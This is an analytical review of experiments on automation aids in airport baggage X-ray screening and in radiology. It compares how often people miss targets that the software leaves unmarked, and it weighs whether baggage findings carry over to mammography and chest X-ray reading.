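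## What baggage screening results can and cannot say about radiologists

Researchers have tested about a hundred professional screeners at a time with X-ray images of baggage, and 3 to 50 readers at a time with mammograms or chest X-rays. In all the radiology experiments, readers also judged the same lesions without the software. The table lists the main experiments in both fields, with baggage first. The last column gives the share of unmarked targets that people missed with the software and, in brackets, the share they missed without it.

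| Experiment | Participants | Images with a target | What the aid marks | Unmarked targets per person | Unaided comparison | Unmarked targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) | 30 screeners, 30 students | 50% | guns and knives | none, only miscues | separate groups | could not occur |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues (2020) | 120 students | 50% | guns and knives | 12 or 36 | no | not reported |
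| Hügli and colleagues (2020) | 122 screeners | about 9% with an explosive | explosives | 14 to 79% of complete bombs | yes | at most 27% of complete bombs, with the weakest aid |
| Rieger and colleagues (2021) | 45 novices | 50% | the whole bag, for guns and knives | 2 | same people | not reported |
| Huegli and colleagues (2022), devices in trays | 98 screeners in all | 4% with a bomb, 12.5% with any threat | explosives | 4 | separate group | 60% |
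| The same, devices in bags | as above | as above | explosives | 4 | no | 82% |
| Huegli and colleagues (2025) | 99 screeners | 12% with a bomb, 24% with any threat | explosives | 16 | no | at most 28 to 40% |
| *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026) | 18 students | 30% | guns, knives, scissors, cutters | 3 to 9 for each type of alarm | no | not reported |
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004) | 39 mammogram readers | 50% | possible cancers | 9 | separate group | 79% (54%) |
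| Alberdi and colleagues (2008) | 50 mammogram readers | about a third | possible cancers | 34 features | same readers | 4.7 points more than without the aid |
| Bernstein and colleagues (2023) | 5 radiologists | 50% | the whole chest X-ray, with boxes in one session | 4 | same readers | 21 to 33% (3%) |
| Nottingham team (2026) | 10 mammogram readers | 67% | possible cancers | 14 | same readers | 61% (29%) |
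| Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) | 3 radiologists | 67% | nodules and masses | 24 | same readers | 56% (43%) |

Several baggage experiments included an unaided condition, but none of the papers gives the unaided miss rate for the threats that the aid left unmarked. The baggage percentages therefore depend heavily on how hard the threats were to recognise, so they are hard to compare even with each other.

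### Why the omission rates for bombs differ so much

The aids in the 2022 and 2025 experiments were almost the same. Both marked 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 9% and 7% of the other images, respectively. In both, the absence of a frame lowered the odds of a bomb by a factor of about 3.6, so screeners had equally good reason to trust it. Yet screeners missed 60 to 82% of the unmarked bombs in 2022 and at most 28 to 40% in 2025.

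The type of bomb most likely explains the difference in results. In the 2022 study, the bombs were inside laptops, kettles and other devices that hid their parts, and unaided screeners probably found 45% of them or fewer. In the 2025 study, they were complete bombs of the kind that trained screeners usually recognise.

Difficulty also affects how much a missing frame should influence a screener. In the model behind d′, the best criterion is

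c = ln β / d′

where β is the evidence threshold from the contingent criterion model described earlier. When the absence of a frame lowers the odds of a bomb by a factor of 3.6, β rises by the same factor and c rises by ln 3.6 / d′, which is 1.28 / d′. The lower the screener's sensitivity, the larger the rise. Someone who can plainly see a bomb's wires and detonator has little use for the aid's opinion, whereas someone looking at an ambiguous laptop has good reason to use it.

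The table applies this formula to both kinds of bomb, assuming that unaided screeners stop 5% of harmless bags and find 85% of complete bombs. The 2025 experiment had no unaided group, but 85% is within the range that screeners achieved on complete bombs in 2020 with various aids.

| | Complete bombs | Bombs inside devices |
|---|---|---|
| Found without the aid (assumed) | 85% | 45% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.7 | 1.5 |
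| Unmarked bombs missed if screeners ignore the missing frame | 15% | 55% |
| Unmarked bombs missed if screeners use it as well as theory allows | 29% | 83% |
| Measured | at most 28 to 40% | 60% in trays, 82% in bags |

The same attitude to the aid can therefore produce both results. Screeners who ignored the aid would already miss 40 percentage points more of the bombs inside devices. The figure for trays is close to what the model predicts for screeners who ignore the missing frame. The figure for bags suggests full trust in the aid, but devices in bags are harder to inspect than the second column assumes, so less trust would be enough to produce it.

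The 2022 results suggest that the choice of bombs matters. Screeners missed 83% of the unmarked bombs in notebooks and 60% of those in other devices, yet the hit rate across all 16 bombs did not differ significantly between device types. If the overall hit rates were equal, the hit rate for marked bombs must have been about eight percentage points higher in notebooks. The unmarked notebook bombs may have been unusually hard to see. Or screeners may have relied more on the aid with notebooks, which would lead them to find more marked bombs but miss more unmarked ones. Each screener saw only two unmarked bombs in each type of device, too few to tell which explanation is right.

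The number of unmarked bombs doesn't bias the omission rate, but a rate based on four bombs is much less stable than one based on 16. If unaided hit rates vary from bomb to bomb with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average for four randomly chosen bombs has a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 5 for 16 bombs. An unlucky choice of bombs could explain part of the gap between the experiments, but probably not all of it.

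Screeners in the 2025 experiment also had more chances to learn that the aid misses bombs. Their practice images included eight bombs, so they probably saw about two unmarked ones and received feedback on them. During the test, every unmarked bomb a screener found was further evidence of the aid's limits. Screeners in the 2022 experiment overlooked unmarked bombs much more often, and they learned nothing from the ones they overlooked. Huegli and colleagues cite a simulated military task in which people reported noticing an aid's errors more easily when the images were clear. Bombs that are hard to detect may therefore keep trust in the aid too high, although neither experiment measured this.

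A stricter criterion can't explain the gap. A screener with a d′ of 2.7 who missed 60% of the bombs would stop only about two in every 1,000 harmless bags, whereas the tray group stopped nine in every 100 harmless images without a frame. The scoring rules make the gap look smaller than it is, because in the 2022 study stopping the bag for any reason counted as finding the bomb. Differences between the participants may explain a little of the gap. The average age of the screeners was 28 in the 2022 study and 41 in the 2025 study. Almost half of the 2022 screeners had less than a year's experience, and the researchers dropped the seven weakest screeners from the 2025 study.

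### How the two jobs differ

An explosives detection system looks for only some of the threats a screener must find, so the screener still has to search every bag for weapons. In mammography, the reader and the software both look for cancer, so the reader has no other search to keep attention on an unmarked image. This is probably the most important difference between the two tasks, and it should lead to more omission errors in mammography. The difference is smaller for a radiologist who must check a chest X-ray for many diseases with software that marks only nodules. It also shrinks when airports add software that detects guns and knives.

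**Prevalence.** In the Dutch breast screening programme, 0.72% of women have cancer, while 1 to 2% of checkpoint images contain simulated explosives. The lower prevalence should make readers more reluctant to recall a woman and so increase omission errors. The risk that remains when the software marks nothing may be similar in the two jobs. If mammography software had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the figures Matsumoto and colleagues chose for their simulated AI, about one in 550 women without a mark would have cancer. With the state-of-the-art explosives system at a prevalence of 1%, one in 567 bags without a frame contains an explosive.

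The radiology experiments are much further from these conditions than the experiments with bombs, because a third to two-thirds of their images contained a target. If people miss more targets when targets are rare, omission rates in daily reading could be higher than in these tests. Studies of medical readers have had mixed results on whether rarity has this effect.

Screeners often have a limit of 15 seconds per image, while readers in the Nottingham experiment took a median of 25 seconds over unmarked mammograms when they worked with the AI. More time should mean fewer misses with or without an aid, so it should lower radiologists' omission rate more than it narrows the gap between their rates with and without an aid. Rieger's novices missed more threats when they had less time but did not depend more on the aid.

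**Several targets.** The bags in these experiments never contained more than one threat, and Rieger's team warns that people might search differently if they had to find several. One threat is enough to stop a bag at a checkpoint, and one suspicious area is enough to recall a woman for tests that can find any others. But a radiologist planning treatment needs to find every lesion, and could stop searching after seeing a marked lesion, before reaching an unmarked one. According to a review of such errors cited by Huegli and colleagues, people are more likely to miss a target that looks different from the one they searched for first. This should increase omission errors in diagnosis, though not in screening. None of the five radiology experiments in the table examined it.

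**Training and feedback.** Threat image projection gives screeners regular feedback. If the aid leaves some projected bombs unmarked, as it does real ones, they can also learn how much to trust it. A mammogram reader who clears a woman with an unmarked cancer may not learn of it for a year or two, if ever, so radiologists who trust their aid too much should take longer to correct this. Their longer training should help them recognise more lesions unaided, which would lower the omission rate but not necessarily the excess.

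Radiologists can often compare an image with earlier ones of the same patient and read about the patient's symptoms. This information should reduce omission errors, because a shadow that has grown since the last examination is evidence of disease whether or not the software marks it. Screeners have no earlier image of a bag. A radiology experiment that withholds earlier images would therefore probably overstate how often radiologists make these errors in practice.

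Many breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, whereas a bag that a checkpoint screener clears usually goes back to the passenger. A second reader should catch some omission errors, but how many depends largely on whether that reader uses the same software.

Suppose a woman returns for tests if either of two readers asks for it, and the readers' errors are independent. At the Nottingham miss rates for unmarked cancers, both readers would miss 8% of these cancers if neither used AI and 37% if both did. That excess of 29 points is almost as large as the 32 points for a single reader. If only one used AI, both would miss 18%, an excess of about nine points. Real readers tend to overlook the same faint cancers, so the miss rates would be higher, but the example is a reason to let one of the two work without AI.

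**Consequences of false alarms.** A needless bag search takes a few minutes, but a needless recall can mean days of worry and further tests. Radiologists therefore have more reason than screeners to want strong evidence, and will probably dismiss more doubtful areas that the software has not marked. Experiments don't reproduce this pressure. Working without boxes, one of Matsumoto's radiologists reported a lesion in 37% of the healthy images, while unaided screeners in the 2022 experiment stopped only about 5% of harmless bags.

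### The case for applying baggage results to radiology

Screeners and radiologists both search flat images of overlapping solid objects for a target, such as a bomb or a tumour, that is usually absent. Both use software that draws frames around suspicious areas. Models of search and signal detection apply to both tasks.

Research on reading medical images has already been used to make predictions about baggage screening. Rieger and colleagues say the two tasks have much in common. Citing studies of mammography, among others, they predicted that people would find threats more easily in places where threats usually appear, and the experiment confirmed this. The US Transportation Security Administration also told a National Academies committee that it wanted to apply what medicine had learned about reading computed tomography images to explosives detection.

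Baggage research also has advantages. Researchers can recruit a hundred certified screeners at one airport, randomly assign them to groups, and control what the aid marks. In a study of five or ten radiologists, one person's habits can change the result. A harmful effect found in a large, well-controlled baggage experiment is worth looking for in radiology, even if its size there is unknown.

An official of the Australian agriculture department, whose officers search luggage and mail for plants and animal products, says in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) that many lessons from security screening also apply to biosecurity. The department uses the same kind of training software as airports. But because its officers look for different things, it is first asking them to comment on every new image during a three-month pilot. The pilot had no results when the newsletter appeared.

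### The case against

The two experiments with bombs give the best reason for caution. The same research group ran both, with professional screeners and nearly identical aids, but the omission rates differed by at least 20 percentage points because the bombs were different. A rate that changes this much between two sets of bags can't predict the omission rate for mammograms.

Another reason is that anatomy is more predictable than baggage. Chest X-rays show two lungs, a heart and ribs in roughly the same places, while passengers pack their bags however they like. Rieger's team cites research in which expert readers of medical images concentrated on the abnormal features. This skill depends on knowing what a normal body looks like, and a screener can't learn what a normal bag looks like in nearly as much detail. An aid could therefore interfere with a screener's search but hardly affect a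 radiologist who notices the abnormality at a glance. It could also affect radiologists more than screeners, if radiologists easily dismiss their first impression of a faint shadow when the aid doesn't mark it.

The radiology experiments include the unaided miss rates that the baggage experiments lack, so for questions about cause, it makes more sense to use radiology to fill the gaps in baggage research than the other way round.

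### Trust in a missing mark

The baggage experiments suggest, but don't establish, that people may miss more threats when the aid leaves them unmarked. All five radiology experiments also found more such misses on average, and the evidence is better there than in baggage screening.

A drop in detection measured in percentage points in baggage screening can't be applied directly to radiologists. The same change in caution has a different effect depending on how many targets people would have found without the aid. Suppose an aid makes people more cautious about reporting a target, by 0.3 on the z-score scale used for d′ and c. Someone who would have found 97% of the targets would find 94%, a loss of 3 points, while someone who would have found 50% would find 38%, a loss of 12.

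Converting the results to this scale removes much of the effect of difficulty. The last column adjusts for a general reluctance to report cancer. This reluctance is estimated from correctly marked cancers in the 2004 experiment and from healthy images with a false mark in the Nottingham experiment.

| | Unmarked targets found without the aid | Found with the aid | Drop on the scale | Drop after allowing for general reluctance |
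|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 97% | 67 to 79% | 1.1 to 1.4 | |
| Nottingham team | 71% | 39% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004) | 46% | 21% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 57% | 44% | 0.3 | |
| Bombs in devices in trays (2022) | 45% or fewer (estimated) | 40% | 0.1 or less | |

Three of the radiology experiments give values of about 0.3, although their excesses range from 12.5 to 32 percentage points. The agreement may be a coincidence. Matsumoto's figure averages one radiologist who followed the boxes closely and two who did not, and both corrections for reluctance are rough. The software may also have caused some of the reluctance, in which case the corrected values are too low.

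Bernstein's much larger drop is based on only four cancers, and a person read out "Normal" for each of them. The estimate of a small drop for bombs in trays depends on the assumption that the four unmarked bombs were as hard to find as the rest. If that estimate is right, screeners relied less on the absence of a frame than mammogram readers did on the absence of a mark, as expected when the aid covers only explosives.

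People's trust in an aid also seems to depend on what they know about it. In the interviews for *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, students with a 70% reliable aid said they felt they had to check every "safe" image carefully, while those with a 90% reliable aid were willing to follow it. Each group had only six people, but the pattern makes sense. As medical software improves, it would leave a smaller share of cancers unmarked, but radiologists may check unmarked areas less and might miss a larger share of those cancers.

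### Ignored alarms

Screeners dismissed 42 to 54% of the correct frames on bombs in devices, and about half of those on bare explosives when the aid raised many false alarms. Radiologists also dismiss correct marks, but they did so less often in these experiments. Mammogram readers in 2004 failed to recall 19% of the correctly marked cancers. Matsumoto's radiologists missed 11% of the correctly marked lesions, compared with 28% of the same lesions without boxes.

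The difference probably depends largely on what people could see for themselves. According to CASRA, screeners in the 2020 experiment followed alarms on complete bombs more often than alarms on bare explosives, which are harder to recognise. By the same reasoning, radiologists would be more likely to dismiss a correct mark on a faint lesion than on an obvious one.

It is less clear whether repeated false alarms cause radiologists to ignore true ones, as the cry-wolf account holds. None of the five radiology experiments varied the rate of false marks. The test sets also contained so many cancers that a mark was far more likely to be correct than it would be in daily work. If software with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% analysed Dutch screening mammograms, only one in 35 of the women it marked would have cancer. Radiologists might dismiss many more correct marks under those conditions,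 so the low dismissal rates in the experiments are not reassuring.

### Misses after a miscue

Wrong frames from an explosives system lowered screeners' detection of knives by about eight points, averaged over knives with and without a wrong frame. Evidence from radiology only weakly supports the direction of this effect and does not support its size. A general reluctance to recall could explain the whole 13-point excess in the 2004 experiment, and the experiment by Kunar and colleagues tested volunteers, not radiologists.

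Huegli and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested whether a wrong mark makes people miss another target of the same kind, while theirs tested whether an alarm for one kind of threat makes them miss another kind. In mammography, the false mark and the missed lesion both concern cancer. A closer parallel to the baggage result would be a radiologist who looks at a false nodule mark on a chest X-ray and then misses a broken rib. Testing this would be useful because hospitals can buy software that detects only one disease.

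If the colours of the baggage images limited the harm from miscues, as Huegli's team believes, miscues might do more harm on mammograms and chest X-rays, which are grey. CASRA's advice to inspect the whole image after every alarm would add little work for radiologists, but as with baggage screeners, it may not be enough by itself.

### Less searching

Novices screening baggage moved a small window over the image, and on harmless bags they uncovered about four percentage points less of it when they had an aid. The direction and size of this effect don't generalize to radiologists. Eye tracking showed that radiologists with an aid looked at less of the breast in one experiment and more of the lungs in another.

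Readers who rely on recognising abnormal features may also leave much of an image unexamined when they work without an aid. The fastest radiologist in Matsumoto's study covered only about half of the lung area. An aid could harm such a reader's decisions by making a doubtful shadow seem harmless, without shortening the search. Making readers look at every part of the image would not prevent that error.

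### Automated decision as a remedy

Hättenschwiler and colleagues' case for automated decision at airports also applies to radiology, because radiologists can't dismiss a correct mark if every marked patient gets further tests. But the gain would be smaller. For bare explosives, automated decision could recover about 43 of every 100 that screeners had dismissed. If medical software marked 80 of every 100 cancers and radiologists dismissed 11 to 19% of those, automated decision would recover nine to 15 of every 100 cancers.

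A rule requiring further tests whenever the software marks a case would burden people much more in radiology than in baggage screening. Software with a specificity of 80% would send a fifth of healthy women for further tests, and a biopsy is far harder on a patient than a trace test is on a passenger. Sending marked cases to another reader would be closer to the trace test. None of the five radiology experiments tested any such rule.

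Automated decision would not reduce omission errors in radiology either. The medical equivalent of alarm-only screening would be to let AI clear mammograms that no person then reads. In the Nottingham experiment, the median reader with AI still found between five and six of the 14 cancers that the software had missed, or about 14% of all 40 cancers in the test. That share is similar to the 15 to 23% of complete bombs that screeners in the 2025 experiment found without a frame. Readers would have missed those cancers too if they had not seen the unmarked images. In daily screening, the loss would depend mainly on how many cancers the software misses.
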